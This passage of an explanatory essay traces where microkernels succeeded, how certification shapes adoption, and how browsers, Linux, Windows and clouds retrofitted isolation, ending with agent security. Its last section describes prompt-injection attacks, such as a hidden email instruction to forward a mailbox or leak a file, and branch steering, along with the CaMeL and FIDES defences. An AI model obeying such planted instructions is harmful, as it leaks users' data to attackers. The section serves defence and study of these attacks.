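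This is good evidence for the kernel, but it also shows that the kernel is only a small part of the work. The engineers thought that turning a prototype into a product was at least 10 times harder than building the prototype. One important test scenario failed 40% of the time at first, and they kept working until it passed 1,000 runs in a row. They had added many POSIX functions so that teams could reuse existing software, but these functions turned out to be a poor fit for separate servers. For example, mapping a file into a program's memory took several calls between the process server and the file server. If they did it again, they would move some of the servers' functions into libraries that run inside each application.

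### Aircraft, trains and defence

PikeOS, from the German company Sysgo, is a commercial reimplementation of an early L4. Heiser and Elphinstone report that it is used in aircraft and trains and is certified for safety-critical avionics. Aircraft and train makers build far fewer units than phone makers, but aircraft makers have an unusually clear reason to use PikeOS, because they can't sell a plane until regulators have approved the software that keeps it flying.

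seL4 first spread through defence research. The US agency DARPA paid for a project that rebuilt the software of autonomous air and land vehicles around it. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), in *seL4 in Australia*, say that the original vehicles were easy to compromise and that the rebuilt ones resisted professional attackers. The same article mentions a communication device approved for defence information up to the "secret" level. By 2026, according to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, it was also in national security systems and in MEP's equipment for voice communication between aircraft and the ground.

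Most of these successes depended on people who already knew seL4 well. Heiser writes that customers either worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates of his university. The kernel provides so little that he calls it "the assembly language of OSes". He thinks the difficulty of using seL4 has been the largest barrier to its adoption, and expects newer systems built on it to remove that barrier.

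### Home displays

In 2021 Google replaced the Linux-based software on its first Nest Hub, a small screen for the home, with an operating system called Fuchsia. It later moved two other Nest Hub models to Fuchsia. Fuchsia's new kernel, Zircon, runs drivers and file systems as separate programs, although according to Google's documentation Fuchsia does not aim for the smallest possible kernel. Google says it designed Fuchsia for security and easier updates.

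Owners received Fuchsia as a software update and saw much the same screen as before. Google avoided the compatibility trap because it made the device and supplied nearly everything that ran on it. No rule required the change, and a crashed kitchen display does little harm, so neither certification nor the consequences of failure explain Google's choice.

### What certification requires

Cars, aircraft and security products each have their own standard.

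**ISO 26262** covers electronics in road vehicles. Engineers score each hazard for severity (S, from 1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it matters (E, 1 to 4), and how hard it is for the driver to control (C, 1 to 3). The sum gives the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL:

**S + E + C = 10 → ASIL D; 9 → C; 8 → B; 7 → A; lower → ordinary quality control**

Sudden brake failure can kill, matters on every journey and leaves the driver few options, so it scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. Higher levels require the developer to document more analysis, testing and independent review.

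**DO-178C** covers software in aircraft. Its levels run from A, where a failure could cause a crash, down to E, where it would not affect safety. Level A has 71 objectives and Level D has 26. At Level A, tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program deploys the brakes only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is idle, three tests are enough: both true, only the first true, and only the second true. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, so a large program needs many tests.

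Under the **Common Criteria**, a security standard, the vendor states what the product protects and against whom, and an independent laboratory checks those claims. The checks traditionally range from level 1, which is basic testing, to level 7, which requires a formally verified design. Versions of Windows and Linux have reached level 4, so a small kernel is an advantage only when the buyer requires a higher level.

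ISO 26262 and DO-178C both give developers a financial reason to isolate software. If critical and non-critical software run on the same processor, the developer must either treat all of it as critical or show that the non-critical part cannot interfere with the rest. A car computer might have 20,000 lines of code that monitor the brakes and a million lines that run the entertainment screen. If meeting the highest safety level adds $50 a line (an invented figure), treating everything as critical adds $51 million. With reliable isolation, the extra cost is $1 million plus the cost of certifying the kernel.

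A supplier can spread that last cost over many customers. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland has certified a version of QNX to ASIL D, and its maker tells carmakers that they therefore need to certify only the safety-critical components they build themselves. Developers can also change a driver or file system that runs outside the kernel without re-examining the kernel.

A certificate shows the buyer that an outsider has checked the vendor's claim. In the adoption inequality, it raises the share of the risk that the buyer believes the design removes. Where a customer or regulator requires the certificate, uncertified products are ineligible, however fast or cheap they are. 512 Pixels quotes Apple as saying that Common Criteria certification is a deciding factor in purchases for customers such as the US government.

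Such demand appears to have grown. QNX tracks the royalties it expects from designs that customers have already chosen. BlackBerry (2026), QNX's owner, put the total at $950 million in April, and *QNX特许权使用费创历史新高，嵌入式软件为何重获关注？* (宁, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, reported that it exceeded $1.2 billion by October. QNX's head for Greater China told the reporter that customers come to the company when they need functional safety, cybersecurity or compliance with foreign rules. He has an interest in promoting the product, and part of the increase came from robots, factories and medical devices. But his account fits the incentives, because a Chinese carmaker needs a certificate to export but may manage without one if it sells only at home.

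### What certificates leave out

Certification is slow. US federal buyers rely on FIPS 140, a separate standard for cryptography, and a laboratory can finish testing software against it only after the vendor has released that software. Apple's *Secure Enclave Processor security certifications* reports that the enclave's cryptographic software from 2021 was validated in June 2025, almost four years later, and lists all newer versions as not yet certified. A customer who insists on the certificate must use old software or wait, which is a severe time-to-deployment tax.

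A certificate also doesn't prove a product has no bugs. In 2021 BlackBerry disclosed a memory-allocation flaw in older QNX products that could let an attacker crash a device or run code on it. The affected products included early releases of QNX OS for Safety, the edition for safety-critical systems. The flaw was in a standard library, not the kernel. Heiser notes that the commercial microkernel systems QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx have all had critical vulnerabilities.

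### What a proof costs

The proof of seL4's correctness goes further than any of these certificates. Heiser puts the work at 11 person-years for 8,500 lines of C, not counting tools that other projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 24 lines for each line of C. Each person therefore verified an average of about 770 lines of C a year. If a year of an expert's time costs $200,000, the proof cost about $2.2 million, or $260 per line of C.

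Heiser says this cost is no more than the industry spends on high-assurance code without a proof, but that it makes sense only for a component that many products can reuse. Spending also continued after the first version, and the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines to cover more processors and properties.

Size matters even more for proofs than for certificates, because the effort grows with the square of the length of the specification:

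**effort for one block of size n: n²**
**effort for k separate blocks of size n/k: k × (n/k)² = n²/k**

A kernel with a specification ten times as long as seL4's would need 100 times the effort, or about 1,100 person-years. Splitting that specification into ten independent parts would reduce the figure to 110. Heiser calls this highly optimistic, because the parts need extra specifications for how they work together. Splitting also helps little inside seL4, whose functions depend heavily on one another. It helps more with the servers above the kernel, where isolation lets engineers verify one component at a time.

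The seL4 proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it relies on a small amount of unproved assembly and start-up code. It covers only one processor core and does not rule out leaks through timing. As of 2026, it also did not cover the mechanisms that guarantee each program its share of processor time, which matter in the cars and aircraft where seL4 would be most useful.

### QNX on phones and tablets

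BlackBerry bought QNX in 2010, when phones were still its main business. It used QNX as the base for its 2011 tablet's system and then for BlackBerry 10, the phone system it released in 2013 (Autocar Professional, *67% of QNX Wins Now Direct with OEMs*). By 2015 the company was selling an Android phone, and in 2016 it stopped designing phones.

BlackBerry controlled both the hardware and the operating system, and it had a reputation for security among companies and governments. But app compatibility held it back. BlackBerry 10 could run many Android apps, but it could not match the full selection on its rivals' phones. Meanwhile, BlackBerry 10's kernel was spreading through cars.

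### The American security ratings of the 1980s

In 1983 the US Department of Defense published a set of security ratings for computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings rose from D through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. A C2 system needed individual logins, access controls and a record of who did what, while an A1 system needed a formal specification of its design and a mathematical argument that the design enforced the security policy. The department hoped that the promise of government demand would lead companies to build such systems.

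Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, spent most of the 1980s on a system meant to earn the A1 security rating. Its VAX security kernel was a small program that divided one VAX computer into several virtual machines, each running one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep their existing software. The system was already working at test sites when Digital cancelled it in 1990, before the first sale.

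People who worked on the project have since said that too few buyers committed to the product. It had taken years to build, it lacked the Ethernet support that customers expected by then, and export controls restricted sales abroad. Government purchasing rules required only a C2 rating for most agencies, and vendors could reach C2 by adding features to their existing systems. Windows NT received a C2 rating in 1995.

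The ratings solved what was supposed to be the main problem, that buyers couldn't see how secure a system was. But an agency could buy a C2 system without breaking any rule, and it got more software sooner. An aircraft maker has no such choice, because the required level depends on what happens if the software fails, and regulators won't let the plane fly unless the software meets that level.

### The conditions these markets share

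Five conditions could explain where microkernels won. The table compares them across the cases, and some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Case | Few, fixed programs | One company controls the device or processor | Failures cost that company | Certificate required | Speed to spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 in modems | Mostly | Yes | Partly | No | Little |
| L4 in Apple's enclave | Yes | Yes | Yes | By some buyers | Yes |
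| MINIX in Intel chipsets | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Yes |
| QNX in cars | Mostly | Yes | Yes | For critical parts | Some |
| PikeOS in aircraft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some |
| seL4 in defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often | Some |
| Fuchsia on displays | Yes | Yes | A little | No | Some |
| *QNX on phones* | No | Yes | Partly | By some buyers | Some |
| *VAX security kernel* | No | No | Partly | Rarely at A1 | Little |

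The successful systems in the first seven rows all run a largely fixed set of programs, and one company decides what runs on each. BlackBerry's phones suggest that a company's control over software isn't enough for success when customers expect to choose their own. The serious consequences of failure and the need for certification clearly help microkernels in cars and aircraft, but modems, chipsets and home displays adopted them without a certificate.

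Spare speed seems to matter least. Qualcomm specifically required a kernel that ran its modem software efficiently, and L4 met the requirement.

Fixed programs help partly because they reduce the engineering work. LionsOS, which Heiser and his colleagues are building on seL4, is meant for devices whose job is known in advance, so its designers leave out options that such a device will never need. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. In terms of the catch-up argument, the microkernel team may need less work than its rival to make the same progress here.

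These nine cases are ones that people remember, so they aren't a random sample. Many devices that fit the first two conditions don't use a microkernel. Most home routers, for example, run a fixed set of programs chosen by one manufacturer, and most of these routers run Linux. Linux is free, and router chip companies usually supply drivers for it. When they do, a manufacturer needs another reason to choose a microkernel, such as a certificate, a guaranteed response time or a licence that keeps its code private.

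## How the two designs moved towards each other

Huawei used the HongMeng microkernel in both home routers and phones, but its engineers had to weaken the isolation on phones to make them fast enough. Meanwhile, the developers of browsers, Windows and Linux were adding isolation to products that had started with little of it.

### HongMeng on routers, cars and phones

Chen, Miao and colleagues, almost all of them Huawei engineers, describe the project in *Microkernel Goes General* (2024). They first measured HongMeng with every service running as a separate, unprivileged program.

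| | Routers | Cars | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average messages per second | 600 | 7,000 | 41,000 |
| Drivers needed | fewer than 20 | more than 700 | more than 700 |

A request and reply between two such services took 1,439 cycles on a small test board. At 41,000 a second, these exchanges would use about 2% of a 3 GHz processor core. The load could still be a problem, because 2% is an average that doesn't show the busiest moments, such as opening an app, or include the indirect losses.

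Much of the trouble came from page faults, which occur when a program touches a page of memory that the kernel has not yet connected to it. If the page belongs to a file, the memory manager has to ask the file server for it. Each server also keeps its own record of which file pages are in memory, and the two records have to agree. This work took up 16% of the time needed to start an app. Chen and colleagues tried merging the two servers:

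| Arrangement on Huawei's Kirin 9000 chip | Cycles per page fault |
|---|---|
| Separate servers | 7,092 |
| Merged, with two records | 5,290 |
| Merged, with one shared record | 3,785 |
| Linux | 3,432 |

Replacing messages with function calls saved 1,802 cycles, and sharing the record saved another 1,505. Almost half of the savings therefore came from removing duplicate work, which faster messages alone would not have removed. Merging the two services also cut their memory use from 190 to 120 megabytes.

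Phones have even more page faults for ordinary working memory, about 27,000 a second. The memory manager gives the kernel a stock of empty pages in advance, so the kernel can supply one at each of these faults without sending a message. On the Kirin chip, this reduced the time for a read from 1,851 to 456 nanoseconds, compared with 551 on Linux.

Huawei sorts the services into three isolation classes:

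- **Class 0** has no isolation from the kernel, and a call takes 18 cycles. It contains only the layer that translates Linux system calls.
- **Class 1** runs in privileged mode, but hardware features confine each service to its own region of memory. A request and reply takes 752 cycles. On phones, this class holds the memory manager, the file system, the process manager and a few fast drivers.
- **Class 2** consists of ordinary unprivileged programs, at 1,439 cycles. All third-party code goes here, including Linux drivers.

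In cars, where safety matters more, Huawei keeps every service in class 2.

### Keeping Linux's apps and drivers

Chen and colleagues estimated that rewriting the 700 drivers would take more than 5,000 person-years, or about seven for each driver. Instead, Huawei runs unmodified Linux drivers in a class 2 program that contains a cut-down copy of Linux. Updating that copy from Linux 4.19 to 5.10 took fewer than 100 changes to the code that connects it to HongMeng.

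This arrangement was too slow for phone storage, so the engineers wrote a second driver in class 1 to move the data and left starting up, sleeping and error handling to the Linux driver. For small requests, the two drivers together moved data 2.4 times as fast as the Linux driver alone.

The translation layer gives HongMeng binary compatibility with Linux, and it passed Android's compatibility tests. A few apps still failed, including one that relied on Linux reporting events in a particular order, although Linux doesn't guarantee that order and has changed it between versions.

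By 2024 HongMeng was running on tens of millions of devices. Chen and colleagues report that apps started 17% faster than on Huawei's tuned version of Linux, and phones dropped 10% fewer frames. Routers needed 30% less system memory, and cars started in 0.6 seconds instead of 1.5. Some of these gains came from new scheduling rules that the engineers found hard to add to Linux, so they don't show that a microkernel is inherently faster. Creating a process still took about four times as long as on Linux.

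The speed on phones came with weaker security. The file system is merged with the memory manager, which can reach every app's memory, so an attacker who takes over the file system can reach that memory too. On a system with separate servers, the attacker would reach only the files. Class 1 also depends on processor features that may have flaws, and researchers have found attacks on one of them.

HongMeng's core has about 90,000 lines of code, roughly nine times as many as seL4. The engineers found that a complete proof could not keep up with its growth, so they automatically check selected properties of the critical parts. HongMeng has still earned the top car safety level, ASIL D, and a Common Criteria rating above level 6. Even on phones, the Linux drivers remain outside the kernel, so a driver bug can't simply overwrite the kernel's memory.

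### Separate processes in Chrome

By about 2009, several browsers were displaying web pages in sandboxed processes. This protected the computer from a malicious page but didn't protect websites from one another, because an email page and an advertisement could share a process.

*Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes how Google gave each website its own process in Chrome. The work began as a way to contain ordinary browser bugs. Then researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions before it is clear whether they are needed. A malicious page could use it to read anything in its own process, even if the browser had no bugs. In July 2018 Google turned Site Isolation on by default for desktop users (Google, *Mitigating Spectre with Site Isolation in Chrome*, 2018).

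If a page from one site contains a frame from another, Chrome now draws them in two processes. Each process holds a placeholder for the other's part, and a more privileged process passes messages between them. The change took almost 450,000 lines of code. Reis and colleagues compared two equal groups of Windows users over two weeks:

| | Without Site Isolation | With Site Isolation |
|---|---|---|
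| Page processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Total memory, median user | 610 MB | 685 MB |
| Page changes that switch process | 5.7% | 56% |
| Time until content appears, faster loads | 457 ms | 467 ms |
| The same when going back or forward | 177 ms | 227 ms |

The "faster loads" are those at the 25th percentile. Chrome switched processes ten times as often, but most pages appeared only about 2% later, because Chrome starts the new process while waiting for the network. The delay was larger when going back to a stored page, which involves little waiting.

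Google paid for the engineering behind Site Isolation, which increased users' memory use by 9 to 13%. Google had first tried to block Spectre by changing how Chrome compiles web programs, but changes of this kind can slow some programs by up to 15%. With Site Isolation on, Chrome could remove them.

Google gave up some protection to keep existing websites working. Web security rules treat parts of a site, such as its mail and its shop, as separate, but in up to 13.4% of page loads, a page changes which part it counts as while running. Chrome therefore separates whole sites from each other, but not the parts within each site. The engineers received about 20 reports of bugs in their code, and a few websites had to change.

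On Android, Google initially isolated only the sites where users enter passwords, according to Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019). Phones have less memory to spare than desktop computers, which probably explains the limit.

### The Meltdown patches

Researchers disclosed Meltdown alongside Spectre in January 2018. To avoid switching address spaces at each system call, operating systems had been mapping the kernel's memory into every program's address space and marking it off limits. On affected processors, Meltdown let a program read that memory anyway.

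The remedy, page-table isolation, removes nearly all of the kernel's memory from each program's address space, so the processor has to switch address spaces each time it enters or leaves the kernel. This gave Linux one of the main sources of overhead in a microkernel, but its drivers still shared the kernel's memory.

The slowdown depends on how often a program makes system calls. If the patch added 500 cycles to each call on a 3 GHz core, a phone making 61,000 calls a second (the average Chen and colleagues measured) would lose 1% of one core. A busy server making 600,000 calls a second would lose 10%, as much as the largest typical slowdown for L4Linux in 1997.

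Linux, Windows and macOS adopted the remedy within weeks of one another and turned it on by default for affected processors. Machines ran slower, but their owners could keep using the same programs unchanged. Buyers could see that the danger was real because researchers had demonstrated the attack. No vendor lost customers to a faster rival on the same processors, because the rivals slowed down too. A slowdown that might lose one company a sale is much easier to accept when it affects almost everyone and requires no new software.

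### Security software in the Windows kernel

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the Windows kernel, so the fault crashed whole machines, and many could not restart. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion.

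Security companies had reasons for working in the kernel. A kernel driver can inspect a new program and stop it before it does anything, while security software outside the kernel used to find out only after the program had started. Malware can also disable a security product more easily if both have the same privileges.

Four months after the outage, Microsoft began a project to let these security products work outside the kernel. Windows now monitors files, programs and settings for them and notifies them of events, which they can have Windows block. In *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), Microsoft promised selected companies a private trial in July 2025. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, the system became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, 28 months after the outage.

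Bitdefender and Sophos planned to release the first products to use it by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon and a preview version of Microsoft's Defender should follow in early 2027. But CrowdStrike says the new system will "augment the kernel-level protection" that Falcon already has. Falcon therefore seems likely to keep some code in the kernel, where a similar fault could still crash the machine. An executive at the security company ESET had predicted this kind of mixture in comments to CIO Dive.

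Most of the work falls on Microsoft and the security companies, which have had to go through decades of old code. Customers may find the new products slower. Older products still run, because Microsoft hasn't banned security software from the kernel.

Microsoft has been stricter with drivers approved under an old signing programme. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) announced that Windows would stop trusting them by default, although Microsoft kept a list of exceptions for compatibility.

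This is the opposite of what Microsoft did with NT 4.0's graphics code, but it covers only one kind of software, and only where its makers choose to move.

### Rust in Linux

Rust is a programming language whose compiler rejects most of the memory errors that C, the main language of Linux, allows. These errors have regularly caused security flaws, so the Rust for Linux project lets developers write new drivers in Rust. Koistinen notes in *Asterinas* (2025) that this leaves the rest of the kernel unchanged. Rust drivers still run inside the kernel, so they need no extra messages.

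Rust would have helped with the wireless-driver flaw that Biggs and colleagues examined, because ordinary Rust code would check the length and block the copy. The failed check might still halt the machine, whereas on a microkernel only the driver would stop.

Developers bear the cost, because they have to write each driver again. Existing C drivers go on working, with whatever bugs they have.

A more ambitious project, Asterinas, is a new kernel written entirely in Rust. Only a small core can bypass Rust's checks. The rest also runs in privileged mode, but the compiler restricts what it can do. In June 2025 Asterinas supported 206 of Linux's 368 system calls and apparently could not yet run applications. Its developers don't plan to support Linux's driver modules, so they face the same catch-up problem as microkernel developers.

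### Virtual machines in the cloud

Cloud companies rent parts of the same computer to customers who have no reason to trust one another. If the customers shared one Linux kernel, a single flaw in it might expose them all. Cloud companies therefore commonly give each customer a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer and has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor, the layer that divides up the real hardware.

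The result resembles L4Linux, with one boundary around a whole Linux system and little isolation inside it. Customers can keep their existing programs, but their rent includes the cost of duplicated work, because each virtual machine needs memory for its own kernel. Chen and colleagues decided against virtual machines for HongMeng's drivers because two kernels would then manage the same memory and schedule the same work.

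Smaller virtual machines reduce this overhead. Amazon's Firecracker, released in 2018, imitates only a few simple devices and starts in a fraction of a second, so Amazon can give even a short job its own virtual machine. Companies now sell similar virtual machines for running agents.

Isolation was part of what cloud companies sold, because they could hardly rent one computer to rival businesses without a convincing boundary between them. No single disaster forced them to adopt it. Some providers draw the boundary elsewhere. According to a reader's comment under Koistinen's article, Cloudflare runs code from different customers in one process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep it separate.

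### Four ways to divide Linux

Heiser's lecture slides *Why Change the Kernel When You Have seL4?* (2025) compare the main ways of adding isolation to Linux's 40 million lines of code.

| Approach | Protection | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Write modules in Rust | Protects the kernel from the module | Doesn't protect the module from the kernel; needs new code |
| Divide the kernel's memory into partitions | Protects partitions from one another | Needs special hardware; the core kernel can still reach everything |
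| Add a small monitor above the kernel | Protects partitions, with full trust only in the monitor | Needs special hardware; may interfere with virtual machines |
| Run modules as programs on a microkernel | Protects all modules from one another | Possible message overhead |

HongMeng's class 1 is close to the third approach, and its class 2 to the fourth. Heiser prefers the fourth and argues that its overhead would be small. The phone makes 61,000 system calls a second, and he assumes that every call needs two request-reply exchanges of 1,000 cycles each. That comes to 122 million cycles a second, or 4% of a 3 GHz core.

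Heiser supports this with measurements of LionsOS, his group's system for fixed-purpose devices. Handling one network packet takes 15 switches between programs on LionsOS and two on Linux. From these counts, he expected LionsOS to lose up to 17% of a core at one gigabit a second. But in his tests Linux used 1.8 to 3.5 times as many cycles per byte as LionsOS. LionsOS's shared networking code has fewer than 1,000 lines, while Linux's has about a million, so LionsOS had much less work to do.

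A phone can't avoid as much of that work, because it has to support programs its makers have never seen. Heiser's 4% also leaves out the duplicate records that slowed HongMeng's page faults. He acknowledges that a general-purpose system would have this overhead, and names fork, the Unix function that copies a running program, as the real test. At first, HongMeng took 150 milliseconds to fork a typical app, compared with about 30 on Linux. Huawei reduced this to 60 by doing parts of the work in parallel.

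### Who decided, and what had to keep working

| Change | Trigger | Main cost | Who paid | Older software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HongMeng, to 2024 | Safety needs; cost of maintaining a custom Linux | Engineering; weaker isolation on phones | Huawei | Nearly all worked |
| Site Isolation | Browser bugs, then Spectre | 9–13% more memory | Google and users | Nearly all worked |
| Meltdown patches | A public flaw | Slower system calls | Machine owners | Worked |
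| Windows security platform | The CrowdStrike outage | Rewriting products | Microsoft and security companies | Still allowed |
| Rust in Linux | Repeated memory errors | Writing drivers again | Developers | Worked |
| Cloud virtual machines | Strangers sharing computers | Extra memory and processing | Customers, through rent | Worked |

Most of these changes came from companies and projects that already controlled a widely used product. They often added the protection as the default, so most users never had to choose between a safer system and a more familiar one. Public attacks or failures sped up three of the six changes.

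Compatibility limited how much isolation the developers could add. Chrome separates sites from each other but doesn't separate the parts of a single site, Windows still lets security companies run code in its kernel, and Linux keeps its old drivers. Users of each product got less isolation than a new design could have offered, but they didn't have to replace their software.

### HarmonyOS 5

HarmonyOS 5, which Huawei launched in October 2024, is the exception. Earlier versions could run Android apps, but developers "redeveloped and migrated" every app from scratch for this one, according to a Huawei executive's post quoted in Yicai's *Devices Running on Huawei's HarmonyOS 5 Top 20 Million*. The encyclopedia entry *HarmonyOS* lists HongMeng as the system's kernel.

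Adoption was slow at first. HarmonyOS 5 took ten months to reach 10 million devices. By late September 2025 it ran on 20 million devices and had just over 30,000 apps and services. By November 2026, versions 5 to 7 ran on more than 100 million phones, tablets and computers and had over 460,000 apps and services, according to Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026).

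Xinhua, China's state news agency, also says that Huawei developed the system without the Linux kernel. That may be true of the code in privileged mode, but the 2024 design still relied on Linux code to run its drivers.

Ma (2026), in *Huawei honors over 70,000 employees, partners*, reports that Huawei invested more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion, in HarmonyOS over more than a decade. By comparison, IBM's failed Workplace OS cost nearly $2 billion. Huawei honoured 61,987 employees and 9,356 outside staff for their part in HarmonyOS, though most of them can't have worked on the kernel. Few companies could assemble the engineers that a newcomer needs, according to the catch-up argument.

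Huawei also had an unusual reason to spend the money. In 2019 the US government restricted American companies' dealings with Huawei, and Google suspended some of its business with it. *Huawei's HarmonyOS powers more than 100m devices* (Liu and Zhang, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, presents HarmonyOS as a response to these sanctions. The sanctions made it riskier for Huawei to depend on Android, so compatibility with Android was worth less. But Ma dates the start of the kernel work to 2016, three years before the sanctions. A new monolithic kernel could also have made Huawei independent of American suppliers, so the sanctions explain its break with Android better than its choice of a microkernel.

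## How safer agent designs work and what they cost

Coding agents have much less internal protection than kernels and browsers, which companies have spent years dividing into separate parts. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much protection the agents lack in *Ring-0 by Default*.

### What coding agents lack

One survey took 116 mechanisms, in 19 groups, from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for an equivalent of each in five widely used agents and in the research literature. Starting from textbooks rather than known attacks helped identify gaps that other surveys had no category for, such as the lack of a trusted clock, which an agent needs if it must not act before a certain date.

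| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as it does in an operating system | 11 |
| Degraded | Exists, but its protection depends on the model's obedience or on a check that another route avoids | 26 |
| Missing | No equivalent found | 65 |
| Mutated | Exists, but behaves too differently for the usual reasoning to apply | 14 |

They also marked nine problems as novel. Tokens, the units of text that a model processes, are one of these because they are both a computing resource and an expense.

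Most of the missing mechanisms are protections, including all six that limit how much of a resource a program may use. Of the 11 that carried over intact, seven are ordinary functions such as reading files. The other four are protections that act only at the boundary between the agent and the computer.

Li and colleagues used three old criteria for a reference monitor, the component that checks every access, to separate real protection from apparent protection. The monitor should be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and simple enough for people to verify. A rule in the model's instructions fails all three criteria. The model may not follow it, and text planted in a document reaches the model through the same input as the rule.

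The phrase "ring 0 by default" comes from the numbered privilege levels of PC processors, where the kernel runs in ring 0 and ordinary programs run in ring 3. The phrase is figurative, because an agent is an ordinary program and the kernel still confines it to the user's account. But the agent has no lower privilege level inside it for untrusted text. By default, the platform carries out whatever the model requests with the user's full authority, even if the idea came from a web page. Li and colleagues attribute this to agent designers treating the model as cooperative, whereas operating-system designers expected that a running program might be hostile.

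For 84 of the 116 mechanisms, the verdict rests on the authors' own analysis of documentation and design rather than observation. They tested 25 mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the command-line coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Sixteen results matched the analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a verdict from missing to degraded. Broadly, the agents checked access inside individual tools rather than at one point that covers them all, trusted their own saved records too readily, and gave helper agents the same rights as the agent that started them.

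These experiments covered one model in unattended runs and did not measure how often attacks succeed. The total of 65 is also a poor measure of risk because it weights every mechanism equally, so a missing debugger counts as much as a missing privilege boundary. However, the exact count doesn't change the pattern that agents gained the functions of an operating system without most of its protections.

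### One boundary around the agent, or several inside it

A sandbox puts one boundary around the whole agent. If the agent paying the plumber's invoice runs in a sandbox, a hidden instruction can't make it read tax records stored elsewhere on the computer. But the agent needs the mailbox to do its job, so the sandbox has to allow that access, and the instruction to forward a hundred emails still works. L4Linux's single boundary had a similar limit. Li and colleagues rate sandboxes as meeting all three criteria, but adding one doesn't change how they rate anything inside the agent.

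The alternative to a sandbox is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, such as an invoice, within the agent, so that the part that decides what to do never reads the untrusted text. This separation usually requires extra calls to the model, which a sandbox does not, and it makes some tasks harder or impossible. Most of the measured drawbacks come from designs that use this separation.

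### One task through CaMeL

The best-known of these designs is CaMeL, from the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to use two models, one with access to tools and one that reads untrusted text. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains the design with an example much like this one.

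Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him the budget file.

1. **The privileged model writes a plan.** It sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails or files. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language:

```
email   = get_latest_email()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", email)
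budget  = get_file("budget")
send_email(to=address, attachment=budget)
```

2. **The interpreter starts the program.** The interpreter is ordinary software, not a model. It fetches the email and stores it under the name `email`. The privileged model doesn't see the contents.
3. **The quarantined model reads the email.** This model has no tools. It can only return a value, which here must have the form of an email address.
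4. **The interpreter records where the data came from.** According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, each value carries one tag for its sources and another for the people who may read it. The address came from the email, so its tag marks it as untrusted. The file's tag lists the people with access to it.
5. **A policy checks the send.** Before calling the email tool, the interpreter passes the request and its tags to a small function that answers "allow" or "deny". One sensible policy allows the send only if the recipient may already read the file. Otherwise the platform can ask the user.

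If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool to do so, and the plan is already written without such a step. The attacker can at most make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Willison's 2023 design would then have sent the file to the attacker, but CaMeL's policy blocks this because the attacker isn't on the file's list of readers.

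The same policy also interrupts the legitimate version of the task if Bob doesn't yet have access to the file. Someone has to write and maintain such policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start approving them all without reading them.

The privileged model also has to plan for everything in advance. If the user asks the agent to do whatever is on a to-do list, the privileged model can't write the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the list. Even simple tasks may fail if a tool returns data in an unexpected format.

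CaMeL's main guarantee covers which actions can happen, but not whether the data in them is right, so false figures in an email can still end up in a summary. An email can also influence which of its planned branches the program takes, an attack researchers call branch steering.

The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected agents that each ran CaMeL. One agent put text from a database into its request to another, which treated the whole request as trusted instructions from its user. In tests on five models, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it separately. None succeeded when the researchers made the agents pass data and instructions through separate channels.

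### Labels in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planning model decide one step at a time. It attaches a label with two parts to every piece of data. One part states whether the data is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, simple rules give the new label:

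**trusted + untrusted = untrusted**

**{Ana, Bob, Carla} + {Bob, Carla, Dev} = {Bob, Carla}**

Under the second rule, only people allowed to read both pieces may read the combination. A model's answer gets the combined label of everything the model was given, because nobody can tell which parts influenced the answer.

Applied naively, these rules would make an agent's whole conversation untrusted after it had read one web page, and a policy that requires a trusted decision would then block every later payment or deletion. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted data with a variable name before the planning model sees the data. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, but its later actions are then restricted.

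In the budget task, the planning model would see a variable name in place of the email's text. The quarantined model would put Bob's address into a second variable, labelled untrusted. FIDES could then send the file if its policy allows sending to anyone who already has permission to read the file. If the policy instead requires a trusted recipient, FIDES would block the call or the user would have to approve it.

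FIDES can also handle some tasks in which the next step depends on what an email contains. For example, the planning model can find out whether an email contains a meeting request by restricting the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". An attacker might change the answer, but one bit is too short to contain an instruction.

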